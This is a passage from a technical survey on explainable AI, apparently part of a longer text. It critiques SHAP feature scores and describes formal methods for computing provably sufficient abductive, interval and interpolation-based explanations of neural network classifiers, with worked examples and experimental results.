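A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one of the decision's abductive explanations, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) showed in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley scores, on which SHAP is based, can be high for irrelevant features, although many people would expect them to be zero or low.

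Their main example has four features that are each 0 or 1. The class is 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) is in class 0. As long as x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0, the class is 0 whatever x₁ is, so {x₂, x₃, x₄} is the only abductive explanation and x₁ is irrelevant. But with all inputs equally likely, x₁ has the largest Shapley score in absolute value, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

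Averaging causes this. Three of the 16 inputs are in class 1, and all three have x₁ = 0, so learning only that x₁ = 0 doubles the probability of class 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. This is correct as an average, but at (0, 0, 0, 0) the other features already rule out class 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common such cases are. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all inputs to these functions.

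| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Most of these functions have no sensible pattern, so the rates for trained classifiers could be quite different. Huang and Marques-Silva later examined two published decision trees and found that an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in one tree and 82 of 486 in the other. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent. These are all small models with discrete features. Nobody can compute exact Shapley scores for a large neural network, so the rate for such networks is unknown.

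The usual argument for Shapley scores is based on axioms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the classic result that no other method of scoring features has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output, interchangeable features get equal scores, an uninformative feature gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The four-feature example is consistent with all of them. The third property doesn't require x₁ to get zero, because changing x₁ can change the class of other inputs. For example, (0, 1, 0, 0) is in class 1 and (1, 1, 0, 0) is in class 0.

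Much of the dispute stems from an ambiguity about whether a feature with "no influence" has no influence on any output or just none on the decision at hand. The axiom covers only the first case. But Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature's contribution is zero if it "has no influence on the prediction", and a reader could easily take this to mean the second.

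Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, question the argument from axioms more generally. The axioms concern games in which players share a payoff, so what the axioms require of an explanation depends on how one turns the problem into a game. For explanations of database query answers, they found that only two of the four axioms clearly translate into something desirable.

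One objection that Huang and Marques-Silva report receiving is that importance scores and abductive explanations measure different things. They reply that they cannot think of any meaning for these scores that would not mislead people. That seems too strong, since the score of x₁ has a clear meaning as an average effect. But the objection defends the mathematics of the scores better than the way people use them, because somebody who asks why the class is 0 and sees x₁ at the top of the list will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

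Minimal adversarial examples, which change the class by altering as few features as possible, never alter irrelevant features. The critics cite this as evidence, but it is not independent support, because the altered features form a contrastive explanation, and the duality theorem already excludes irrelevant features from such explanations.

Another of their examples has five classes, numbered 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8. An input is in class 1 exactly when x₁ = 1, yet for one such input x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₃ gets −0.5. The calculation averages the class numbers as if they were quantities. If we instead count class 1 as 1 and every other class as 0, x₁ gets 0.5 and the other features get 0, as they should. This change does not fix the four-feature example, where it only reverses the signs of the scores.

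Defenders can also say that SHAP usually explains a network's score, not its class. In the worked example with ε = 2, x₁ is irrelevant to the class, but raising it from 0 to 3 with the other features unchanged raises the score of class 1 from 3 to 9, so giving x₁ zero importance for that score would be wrong. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to numerical outputs by treating two outputs as equal when they are within a chosen tolerance. Which features are relevant then depends on the tolerance, much as it depends on ε above.

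Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between the SHAP software's results and contrastive explanations, while Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between its results and exact Shapley scores. If both findings hold generally, the software may be more useful than its theory suggests, for reasons the theory doesn't explain.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping Shapley values and redefining the SHAP scores computed from them. Marques-Silva (2026) presented a corrected version called nuSHAP in an invited talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. One simple redefinition gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the class and 0 if not. Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so that feature's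 Shapley score is always zero. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and each of the other features gets 1/3. The Shapley axioms still hold because only the values assigned to sets of features have changed.

This game also has drawbacks. Bienvenu and colleagues study its counterpart for databases and find the scores hard to compute and sometimes hard to interpret. They prefer to score each item directly by the number and size of the minimal explanations that contain it. They suggest that a similar score could fix some of SHAP's problems with classifiers, but it would take even more computation than SHAP.

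## How large a network can be explained with proof?

The deletion algorithm for abductive explanations is slow, even on tiny networks. It runs one check per feature, and the checks have to run one after another because whether a feature can be freed depends on which others are already free. Later checks also tend to be harder because more features can vary. De Palma and colleagues ran the algorithm with a modern verifier on a network with 20 hidden neurons, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each MNIST image took 183 seconds on average.

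Newer methods run fewer or easier checks. Most compute distance-restricted explanations, for which the chosen distance ε is also called the radius.

### Testing order and groups of features

VeriX (Min Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, starting with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive. Its successor, VeriX+, uses a verifier to choose the order. For each feature, the verifier computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that feature varies, and the features with the highest bounds come first.

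The worked example shows why this helps. Suppose each feature of (1, 1, 3) may change by at most 2.5. The score of class 1 can fall to 5 if only x₂ varies, to 3 if only x₁ varies, and to 2.5 if only x₃ varies. Testing the features in that order frees x₂ and x₁ and leaves the explanation {x₃}. Testing them in the reverse order frees x₃ and leaves the larger explanation {x₁, x₂}.

The order can greatly change the size of an explanation. De Palma and colleagues compared orders on a network with 100 hidden neurons for GTSRB, a collection of photographs of traffic signs. The explanations averaged 852 features with the VeriX order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. Their own order, which uses the predicted class's lead over its closest rival instead of that class's score, gave 287. On MNIST, however, the VeriX+ order did best.

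VeriX+ also tests features in groups, first trying to free half of them at once. If the verifier proves that the class holds with the whole group freed, one check replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits the group in two and continues. On the network with 20 hidden neurons, this reduced the average time from 183 to 65 seconds without changing the explanations. Grouping works well only if long runs of features can be freed together. If no group passes, the method needs nearly twice as many checks as testing features singly, because every failed group adds a check. On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, grouping took 9,165 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 7,980 for single tests.

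### Freeing many features with one calculation

Features that pass the test individually may not be free to vary together, as the worked example showed. At (1, 1, 3), the quantity 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ is 17, and it must not fall below zero. Varying x₁ can lower it by 6, x₂ by 12 and x₃ by 15, so any two together can lower it by more than 17. A verifier that returns only "proved" or "refuted" does not show how far each feature can lower the quantity, so a program cannot combine results for single features to determine whether those features can vary together.

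If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed, because the counterexample remains possible even if other features are freed later. A program can therefore search for many such features in parallel.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gets the missing amounts from the linear bounds of the CROWN family. For each rival class i, these bounds give a linear function of the features that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the original input. Freeing feature j can raise it by at most a cost cᵢⱼ, which is the feature's weight times its largest possible change in the harmful direction. A set A of features passes the *batch certificate* if, for every rival class i,

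bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all features j in A) ≤ 0.

All the features in A can then vary together, because the sum covers their joint worst case. If ties go to the rival class, the inequality must be strict. One backward pass through the network gives all the terms in the sum, and the method doesn't require choosing an order in which to test the features.

Finding the largest set that passes is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a capacity. The capacity for rival i is −bᵢ. With two classes there is only one capacity, and it is optimal to add features in order, starting with those that use the least capacity. With more classes, each feature uses a separate amount of each rival's capacity, and the problem is NP-hard. FAME then uses a simple rule. For each feature, it finds the largest share of any capacity that the feature would use, and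 it takes the feature with the smallest such share.

For example, suppose the capacities for two rivals are 10 and 20. Feature A uses 2 of the first and 8 of the second, feature B uses 7 and 4, and feature C uses 3 and 3. The largest share of either capacity that each feature uses is 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C. FAME takes C and then A, but rejects B because it would bring the total for the first rival to 12, above its capacity of 10. In experiments, the average explanation after one round of this rule had at most about nine more features than with an exact solver, and the rule was 9 to 13 times faster.

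### Repeated tightening

Linear bounds can be too loose for the certificate to free any feature. Over the whole cube in the worked example, the CROWN lower bound on the score of class 1 is (10x₁ − 4x₂ + 7x₃ − 32)/3. At (1, 1, 3) this bound is −5/3, although the true score is 5, so the capacity is negative before any feature has moved.

FAME avoids this by computing bounds only for inputs that differ from the original in at most m features. With m = 1, the neuron h₂ is always zero, so the score of class 1 is exactly 2x₁ + x₃. The capacity is now 5, and freeing x₁ would use 2 of it, x₂ would use 0 and x₃ would use 3. All three would fit, but the bound holds only while a single feature varies, so FAME may free only one, and it frees x₂.

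FAME tries every value of m and keeps the largest set it finds. It then recomputes the bounds for inputs in which the freed features and at most m others vary, and repeats this until a round frees no more features. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually with the same kind of bounds. In the worked example, none of the remaining features passes this test, and the result {x₁, x₃} is one of the three abductive explanations.

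In general, the result is minimal only relative to the linear bounds, since a more precise verifier might free more features. To make it truly minimal, FAME searches for counterexamples to identify features that must stay, then runs VeriX+ with the exact solver Marabou on the rest.

### FAME compared with VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four small networks, two fully connected (FC) and two convolutional (CNN). The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. Each cell gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time:

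| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The most impressive result is for GTSRB-CNN, where FAME found smaller explanations 25 times faster, in 7.4 seconds. But that time does not include proving that the explanations are minimal. The exact check removed almost nothing more and brought the total to 138 seconds, so FAME saves about a quarter of the time when the explanations have the same guarantee.

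For GTSRB-FC, VeriX+ alone found the smaller explanations. This is possible because subset-minimal explanations can differ in size, and FAME's early choices can lead to a larger one. The figures for this network are also hard to reconcile. A single round of FAME left 243 features on average and repeated rounds left 333, even though extra rounds can only free more features. The averages may come from different images.

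### Simplifying the network or its domain

Another way to save time is to run each check on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike on the inputs being checked, by removing them and adding the range of their possible effects to the next layer. The smaller network then outputs a range for each class's score that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score, no allowed change to the free features can make another class score higher in the original network.

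In the worked example, suppose again that the radius is 2.5 and only x₃ is fixed. Then h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. Replacing the neuron with this range makes the score of class 1 at least 3 − 2 = 1 and the score of class 2 at most −1, which proves that x₃ is enough.

If the check fails, the algorithm runs the small network's counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, and the algorithm restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and can go up to the full network, so it arrives at the same explanation as ordinary deletion. For GTSRB, a check took an average of 1.9 seconds with 10 percent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 percent. The method reduced the total time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR-10, and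 from 23,504 to 10,235 for GTSRB.

These times are long compared with those of methods that rely on sampling. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25 percent of its MNIST explanations and 3 percent of its CIFAR-10 explanations were sufficient.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, leave the network unchanged and divide the feature space. They halve the domains of up to three features, which gives at most eight boxes, and check each box with mixed-integer programming. In their example, a neuron applies a ReLU to −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, so the ReLU's input ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. In the half where x₂ is at least 0.35, the input is never negative. The ReLU is therefore linear there, and the solver needs no yes-or-no variable for it.

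Queiroz and colleagues tested slicing on networks with 16 neurons per layer and 9 to 25 features. The explanations hold for the whole feature space, not only within a radius of the input. With four hidden layers, slicing three features reduced the total time on a heart-disease dataset from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds but increased it on a hepatitis dataset from 463 to 626 seconds. With two hidden layers, slicing never helped. The features were chosen at random, and the choice probably matters.

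### Checks that run out of time

In large networks, many checks end without an answer, and explanations from ordinary deletion then mix features that matter with features that were merely too hard to test. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, sorts the features into three groups:

- **Invariants** can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the class stays the same.
- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier found a counterexample.
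- **Unknowns** are features for which it ran out of time.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. The main difference from ordinary deletion is that unknowns stay free in later checks, so the search for counterexamples covers a much larger space.

FaVeX also reuses work from one check to the next. It can start branch and bound from the cases where the last check ended. Its search for a counterexample starts from the point that came closest to changing the class in the previous search, and varies only the newly freed feature. FaVeX begins by testing groups of features, as VeriX+ does, but switches permanently to testing single features once a single feature fails.

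On the GTSRB network with 100 hidden neurons, these changes reduced the average time from 477 to 30 seconds. Most of the gain came from the restricted search for counterexamples. Reusing branches also helped on this network, but it made no real difference on the large networks, where a split that helps one check rarely helps the next.

The largest network in these experiments has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. With ordinary deletion and a limit of 60 seconds per check, the verifier found no counterexamples. Explaining an MNIST image took four hours on average, and the explanation contained 452 features, all of them undecided. With the new definition, it took 74 minutes and the explanation contained 457 features, 207 of which had a counterexample. For CIFAR-10, the time fell from seven hours to less than two, with counterexamples for 467 of 733 features. These are averages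 over only three images per dataset.

De Palma and colleagues call such an explanation optimal relative to the verifier. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the explanation is minimal. Otherwise, it can be larger than necessary, and a counterexample no longer proves that a feature is needed. In the worked example with a radius of 2, {x₃} is an abductive explanation. Suppose FaVeX frees x₁ and then runs out of time on x₂, although x₂ could also vary. When it tests x₃, it lets all three features vary and finds the counterexample (0, 3, 1). The explanation becomes {x₂, x₃}, twice the size of the smallest one. The counterexample also changes x₂, so it does not show that x₃ has to stay fixed when x₂ is fixed.

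Something similar happens in the paper's nine-feature example. The verifier can prove that x₈ may vary together with the first five features, but x₈ ends up in the explanation because the undecided x₇ is also varying. This seems to conflict with the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to add any single feature to the invariants. Even so, explanations in the experiments on large networks were less than 3 percent larger than those from ordinary deletion.

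### Networks built to be explained

Some networks are much easier to explain with proof because of their structure. A neural additive model contains a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs, so one feature's effect on the total never depends on the other features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the smallest possible explanation, which can take exponentially many checks for a general network.

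The classification rule of the worked example has this additive form. At (1, 1, 3) the total is 17, and freeing x₁, x₂ and x₃ can reduce it by up to 6, 12 and 15 respectively. Even the two smallest reductions add up to 18, so only one feature can be free, and the smallest explanation has two features. For any additive model, one can sort the features by their maximum reduction and free them in order, smallest first, for as long as the total allows. No other choice frees more features, since the maximum reductions of any k features add up to at least as much as the k smallest. FAME uses the same arithmetic, but with bounds on the reductions instead of exact values.

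Finding the exact costs would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm narrows down a range for each one until it can rank the features. It does this for all the small networks in parallel. A binary search through the ranking then needs only a few checks on the whole model.

On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, while deletion in order of sensitivity gave 16.3 features in 637 seconds. On FICO HELOC, a home-equity loan dataset, the explanations were also smaller (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds against 250). When each check was replaced with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, explanations on the loan data took 7 seconds, but α,β-CROWN could confirm only 25 percent of them.

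However, an additive model cannot represent interactions between features. For example, it cannot compute "exclusive or". The model's totals at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its totals at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the first two cannot both be below the threshold while the other two are at or above it.

### What explanations of larger networks contain

None of these experiments goes beyond images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the explanations for the larger networks still contain much of the image:

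| Network | Dataset | Radius | Features in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 hidden neurons, with merging | MNIST | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 s |
| Convolutional, with merging | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | limit of 1,000 s |
| ResNet-2B, with FAME | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 548 or 783 of 1,024 | 32 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, with FaVeX | MNIST | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 min |
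| 230,000 ReLUs, with FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 733 | 109 min |

Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Boumazouza and colleagues report that repeated tightening freed 476 pixels on average but that the full method freed only 241. These figures conflict because the full method's last step can only free more pixels, so the table gives both possibilities. De Palma and colleagues do not specify whether the 733 features in the last row are among the 1,024 pixels or the 3,072 colour values.

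The radius matters as much as the size of the network. In the first CIFAR-10 row it is 0.001, which Bassan and colleagues chose because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is about a quarter of one grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so the guarantee covers no image in that format except the original. FaVeX handled much larger radii, but on networks whose training had made them robust and easier to verify. For example, the MNIST network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2.

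When Bassan and colleagues varied the radius on their MNIST network, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at 0.007 to 219 at 0.012.

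## How can an explanation cover a whole region around a decision?

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, so its guarantee does not extend to inputs with slightly different values. In the worked example, {x₁, x₃} covers only the line segment where x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, which has no volume. An input with x₁ = 1.01 and x₃ = 3 is not covered, although raising x₁ only moves it further from class 2. Any explanation that fixes at least one real-valued feature covers a set with no volume, with or without a distance limit. Two patients rarely have the same cholesterol level to several decimal places, so an explanation that fixes this feature may apply only to the patient who prompted it.

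### Intervals in place of exact values

An interval explanation replaces the exact values with ranges. It consists of a set X of features and an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each of them, such that

for all x in the feature space: if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The explanation covers a box of inputs. For example, raising x₁ or x₃ never takes an input out of class 1, so the conditions x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 guarantee that class. This box fills 3/4 × 1/4 = 18.75 percent of the cube.

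*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an inflated explanation as an abductive explanation in which each feature has a set of allowed values that includes the original value. Each set must be maximal, meaning that adding any other value would break the guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The sets need not be intervals, so the definition also works for categorical features. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts an accident risk for a young adult with a red car. The only abductive explanation fixes both the age group and the colour. The inflated explanation allows young adults and seniors, and red, blue, green and black cars.

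Their algorithm inflates an explanation one feature at a time. For a real-valued feature, it moves one end of the interval outwards in small steps until a check fails, then does the same with the other end. Suppose it inflates {x₁, x₃} at (1, 1, 3). If it starts with x₃, it can lower the bound to x₃ ≥ 2, since 6 + 10 = 16. It then cannot lower the bound on x₁, so the result is x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2, which covers 37.5 percent of the cube. If it starts with x₁, it gets x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3, which covers only 24 percent.

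The bound also depends on the step size. With steps of 0.3, the bound on x₃ stops at 2.1. With steps of 2, the first attempt (x₃ ≥ 1) fails and the bound stays at 3. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents a method called Onestep, which avoids steps by solving one optimization problem for each end of each interval. A second method, Twostep, limits how far the first features expand so that the later ones have room. In the worked example, stopping x₁ at 0.5 would allow x₃ ≥ 2.6, and the box would cover 30.6 percent instead of 24 percent. On 12 datasets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6 percent more inputs on average than Onestep's, but took about 56 percent more computing time.

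Even the best order does not give the largest class 1 box that contains (1, 1, 3). That box is x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 3.25 and x₃ ≥ 1.4, and it covers 39.6 percent of the cube. It is in class 1 because 6 + 7 = 13 = 4 × 3.25. Inflating an abductive explanation cannot produce this box, because the box restricts all three features and every abductive explanation of this decision leaves one free. The box x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 2 is smaller, even though it cannot be extended in any direction.

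Izza and colleagues tested their algorithm on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Unlike a neural network, a random forest compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm only has to try finitely many intervals. Inflating an explanation took about seven seconds on average across 38 datasets.

### Explanations of any shape

A box cannot express a trade-off between features. In the worked example, a lower x₁ is harmless if x₃ is high enough, but a box has to set a separate limit for each. Labbaf and colleagues therefore drop all restrictions on the form of the explanation. A space explanation of class c is a formula φ over the features such that

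for all x in the feature space: if φ(x) is true, then κ(x) = c.

For example, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is a space explanation of class 1. As Kolárik and colleagues point out in their tutorial, the earlier kinds are special cases in which φ has a restricted form:

- In an abductive explanation, φ joins equations xᵢ = vᵢ with "and".
- In an interval explanation, φ joins conditions lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ with "and".
- In an inflated explanation, φ joins conditions "xᵢ is in the set Eᵢ" with "and".
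- In a distance-restricted explanation, φ joins equations with the condition that x is within ε of v. With Euclidean distance, the covered set is part of a ball, which no interval explanation can describe.

The definition does not refer to a particular input. A classification rule is also a space explanation, the most general one for its class. Joining two space explanations of the same class with "or" gives another one. A formula that no input satisfies would also qualify, so some versions of the definition require that at least one input satisfy the formula.

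| Formula | Kind | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3 | abductive | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 3 | interval | 18.75% |
| x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 2 | inflated | 37.5% |
| x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 3.25, x₃ ≥ 1.4 | interval, largest box | 39.6% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | space | 50% |
| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | space, classification rule | 91.1% |

### Craig interpolation

With boxes, an algorithm only has to choose the ends of the intervals. If any formula is allowed, it needs some way to find a good one. Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, which the logician William Craig introduced in 1957 and which researchers later adopted for proving programs correct. Suppose that two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

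1. A implies I.
2. I and B contradict each other.
3. I contains only variables that occur in both A and B.

For explanations, A is a known space explanation φ of class c, usually the input itself, written as a formula such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. B is the formula ψ that a verifier uses to search for inputs outside class c. A and B contradict each other because φ guarantees class c.

Any interpolant I of φ and ψ is a space explanation of class c. By the third property, I contains only features, since φ has no other variables. If an input x in the feature space satisfied I but was not in class c, then x, together with the neuron values and scores that the network computes from it, would satisfy ψ. I and ψ would then both be true, which the second property rules out. So every input in the feature space that satisfies I is in class c. By the first property, I covers everything that φ covers,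 including the original input.

### Reading an interpolant off a sum

When the linear inequalities in A and B contradict each other, Farkas' lemma gives a weighted sum of them that proves the contradiction. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, shows that A's part of this sum is an interpolant. A implies it, and adding B's part produces the contradiction. A variable that occurs only in A must cancel within A's part, because B's part has no term to cancel it.

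We can try this on the worked example, with the class condition reduced to its one inequality. The input (1, 1, 3) provides x₁ − 1 ≥ 0, 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₃ − 3 ≥ 0. Class 2 provides 4x₂ − 6x₁ − 5x₃ > 0. Multiplying the first three by 6, 4 and 5 and adding all four gives −17 > 0. The input's part of the sum is the Farkas interpolant:

6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5x₃ ≥ 17.

Its boundary is a plane through (1, 1, 3), parallel to the decision boundary. It covers 39 percent of the cube, slightly less than the largest box.

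The dual method swaps A and B, computes an interpolant and negates it. Class 2's part of the sum is 4x₂ − 6x₁ − 5x₃ > 0, and its negation is

6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5x₃ ≥ 0,

which is the exact classification rule. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes interpolation in linear arithmetic as finding a hyperplane that separates two polyhedra. Here one polyhedron is the point (1, 1, 3) and the other is the class 2 region. The Farkas interpolant puts the plane right against the point, and its dual puts it right against the region. A third method chooses a position in between. With the right-hand side halfway, at 8.5, the formula covers 69.6 percent.

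Labbaf and colleagues call these three versions "strong", "weak" and "mid", because a logically stronger formula is true of fewer inputs. They also use a "stronger" version, which keeps several inequalities instead of adding them all together, and its dual, "weaker". *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) explains that the inequalities from A need to be added together only as far as necessary to eliminate variables that B lacks. The worked example has no such variables, so the result is x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3, which covers 4.7 percent.

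### Interpolants for networks with ReLUs

A solver does not normally have the classification rule in advance, so it has to find a contradiction for each case of the ReLUs. When B splits into cases, Rümmer's rules join the interpolants of the cases with "and". One possible proof for (1, 1, 3) has three cases:

| Case | Contradiction | Strong interpolant | Weak interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | 2x₁ + x₃ ≤ 0, but it is 5 at the input | 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 5 | 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 |
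| h₂ active | x₂ > x₁ + x₃, but 1 < 4 at the input | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | class 2 cannot score higher | true | true |

The strong explanation is "2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 5 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3", which covers 30.3 percent of the cube. The weak one covers 83.3 percent, still less than the whole class region. This proof rules out the second case because h₂ is inactive at the input, without using the scores in that case, so the explanation stops where h₂ switches on, well short of the decision boundary. A different proof of the same fact could give a larger explanation. The user has little control over this, and Kolárik and colleagues call the interpolation algorithms "blind" to the fact that they are explaining a classifier.

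### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

Labbaf and colleagues built these methods into a tool called SpEXplAIn, which uses the SMT solver OpenSMT and offers three strategies that users can combine.

Generalize computes an interpolant from any space explanation. It can start from a single input, as above, or enlarge an abductive or interval explanation that another program has found.

Reduce removes unnecessary conditions from an explanation by finding an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that still contradicts ψ. In the strong explanation above, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 is enough because it keeps h₂ inactive, and the score of class 1 can then never be negative in the cube. Dropping 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 5 shortens the formula and raises its share from 30.3 to 31.8 percent. The quick form of Reduce uses whatever core the solver returns. The minimal form continues until no more conditions can be removed,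 which takes many more solver calls.

Capture focuses on a few chosen features. It splits the starting formula into a part φ_A about these features and a part φ_B about the rest, and computes an interpolant I of φ_A and "φ_B and ψ". The explanation is "I and φ_B". To see how x₁ and x₂ trade off at (1, 1, 3), we keep x₃ = 3 and apply the weak method to the single inequality. The result is x₃ = 3 and x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 3.75. This is easy to read and exact for inputs with x₃ = 3, but it covers no volume because x₃ is fixed again.

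### Experiments with SpEXplAIn

Labbaf and colleagues tested the tool on three networks. The heart-attack network has 13 features and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. A network that estimates obesity levels has 15 features, seven classes and three hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. The third classifies MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. On the heart data, they compared weak interpolants with abductive and interval explanations of the same 303 patients. The table gives averages, and "relaxed" means no longer fixed at the original value:

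| Explanation | Features relaxed | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval, from the abductive one | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant, from the input | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Interpolant, from the abductive one | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 s |
| Interpolant, from the interval one | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

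Interpolation needs only one solver call because it takes the whole explanation from a single proof. That call is easy when it starts from an input, since every feature has a known value and the solver has little to search, but it takes longer when the starting explanation leaves features open. Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited the number of attempts to widen the interval explanations, so more attempts might have made them larger. Neither kind of explanation was simply better, because the sets they covered consistently overlapped without either containing the other.

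Interpolation can produce long formulas. On the heart data, strong interpolants averaged 51 conditions, each of which can involve all 13 features, and a doctor can't read a formula like that. Minimal reduction cut the average to 3.8 conditions but took 17 seconds per explanation, about 400 times as long as computing the interpolant. Quick reduction took less than a second but left 44.6 conditions. On the obesity network, minimal reduction ran out of time. On MNIST, even quick reduction ran out of time, except with the "stronger" method, where it removed nothing.

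The most extreme methods were the least useful. "Stronger" left every feature at its original value on all three datasets, so its explanations covered only the original input. One likely reason is that different cases of a proof need different inequalities. If one case contributes x₁ ≥ 1 and another x₁ ≤ 1, joining them with "and" fixes x₁ at 1. "Weaker" produced formulas averaging 67,331 conditions on MNIST, compared with 209 for "weak".

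Labbaf and colleagues also compared how the running times of SpEXplAIn and VeriX grow with image size and network depth. To test image size, they scaled MNIST images to sizes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and used a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. VeriX, which checks the pixels one by one, slowed down steeply as the images grew, while SpEXplAIn's time stayed fairly stable. When the number of hidden layers rose from one to four, VeriX slowed down moderately and SpEXplAIn much more, likely because SpEXplAIn's solver, OpenSMT, is a general solver with no special treatment of ReLUs.

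### Fixing the states of neurons

In a follow-up study, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) note that the original method never finishes on networks with more than four hidden layers. To address this, they fix some hidden neurons in the states they have at the input. For each of these neurons, they replace the two cases of its ReLU with the one that holds at the input and add the condition for that state to the final explanation. The guarantee remains valid for the original network because the simplified network gives the same output wherever the added conditions hold.

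In the worked example, fixing both neurons leaves a linear network in which the score of class 1 is 2x₁ + x₃. The strong interpolant is 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 5, and the neurons' fixed states add the constraints 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. The explanation covers 60.7 percent of the cube, twice as much as the strong explanation computed from the full network. Fixing the neurons increases coverage here because it replaces a plane through the input, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 3, with the plane where h₂ switches.

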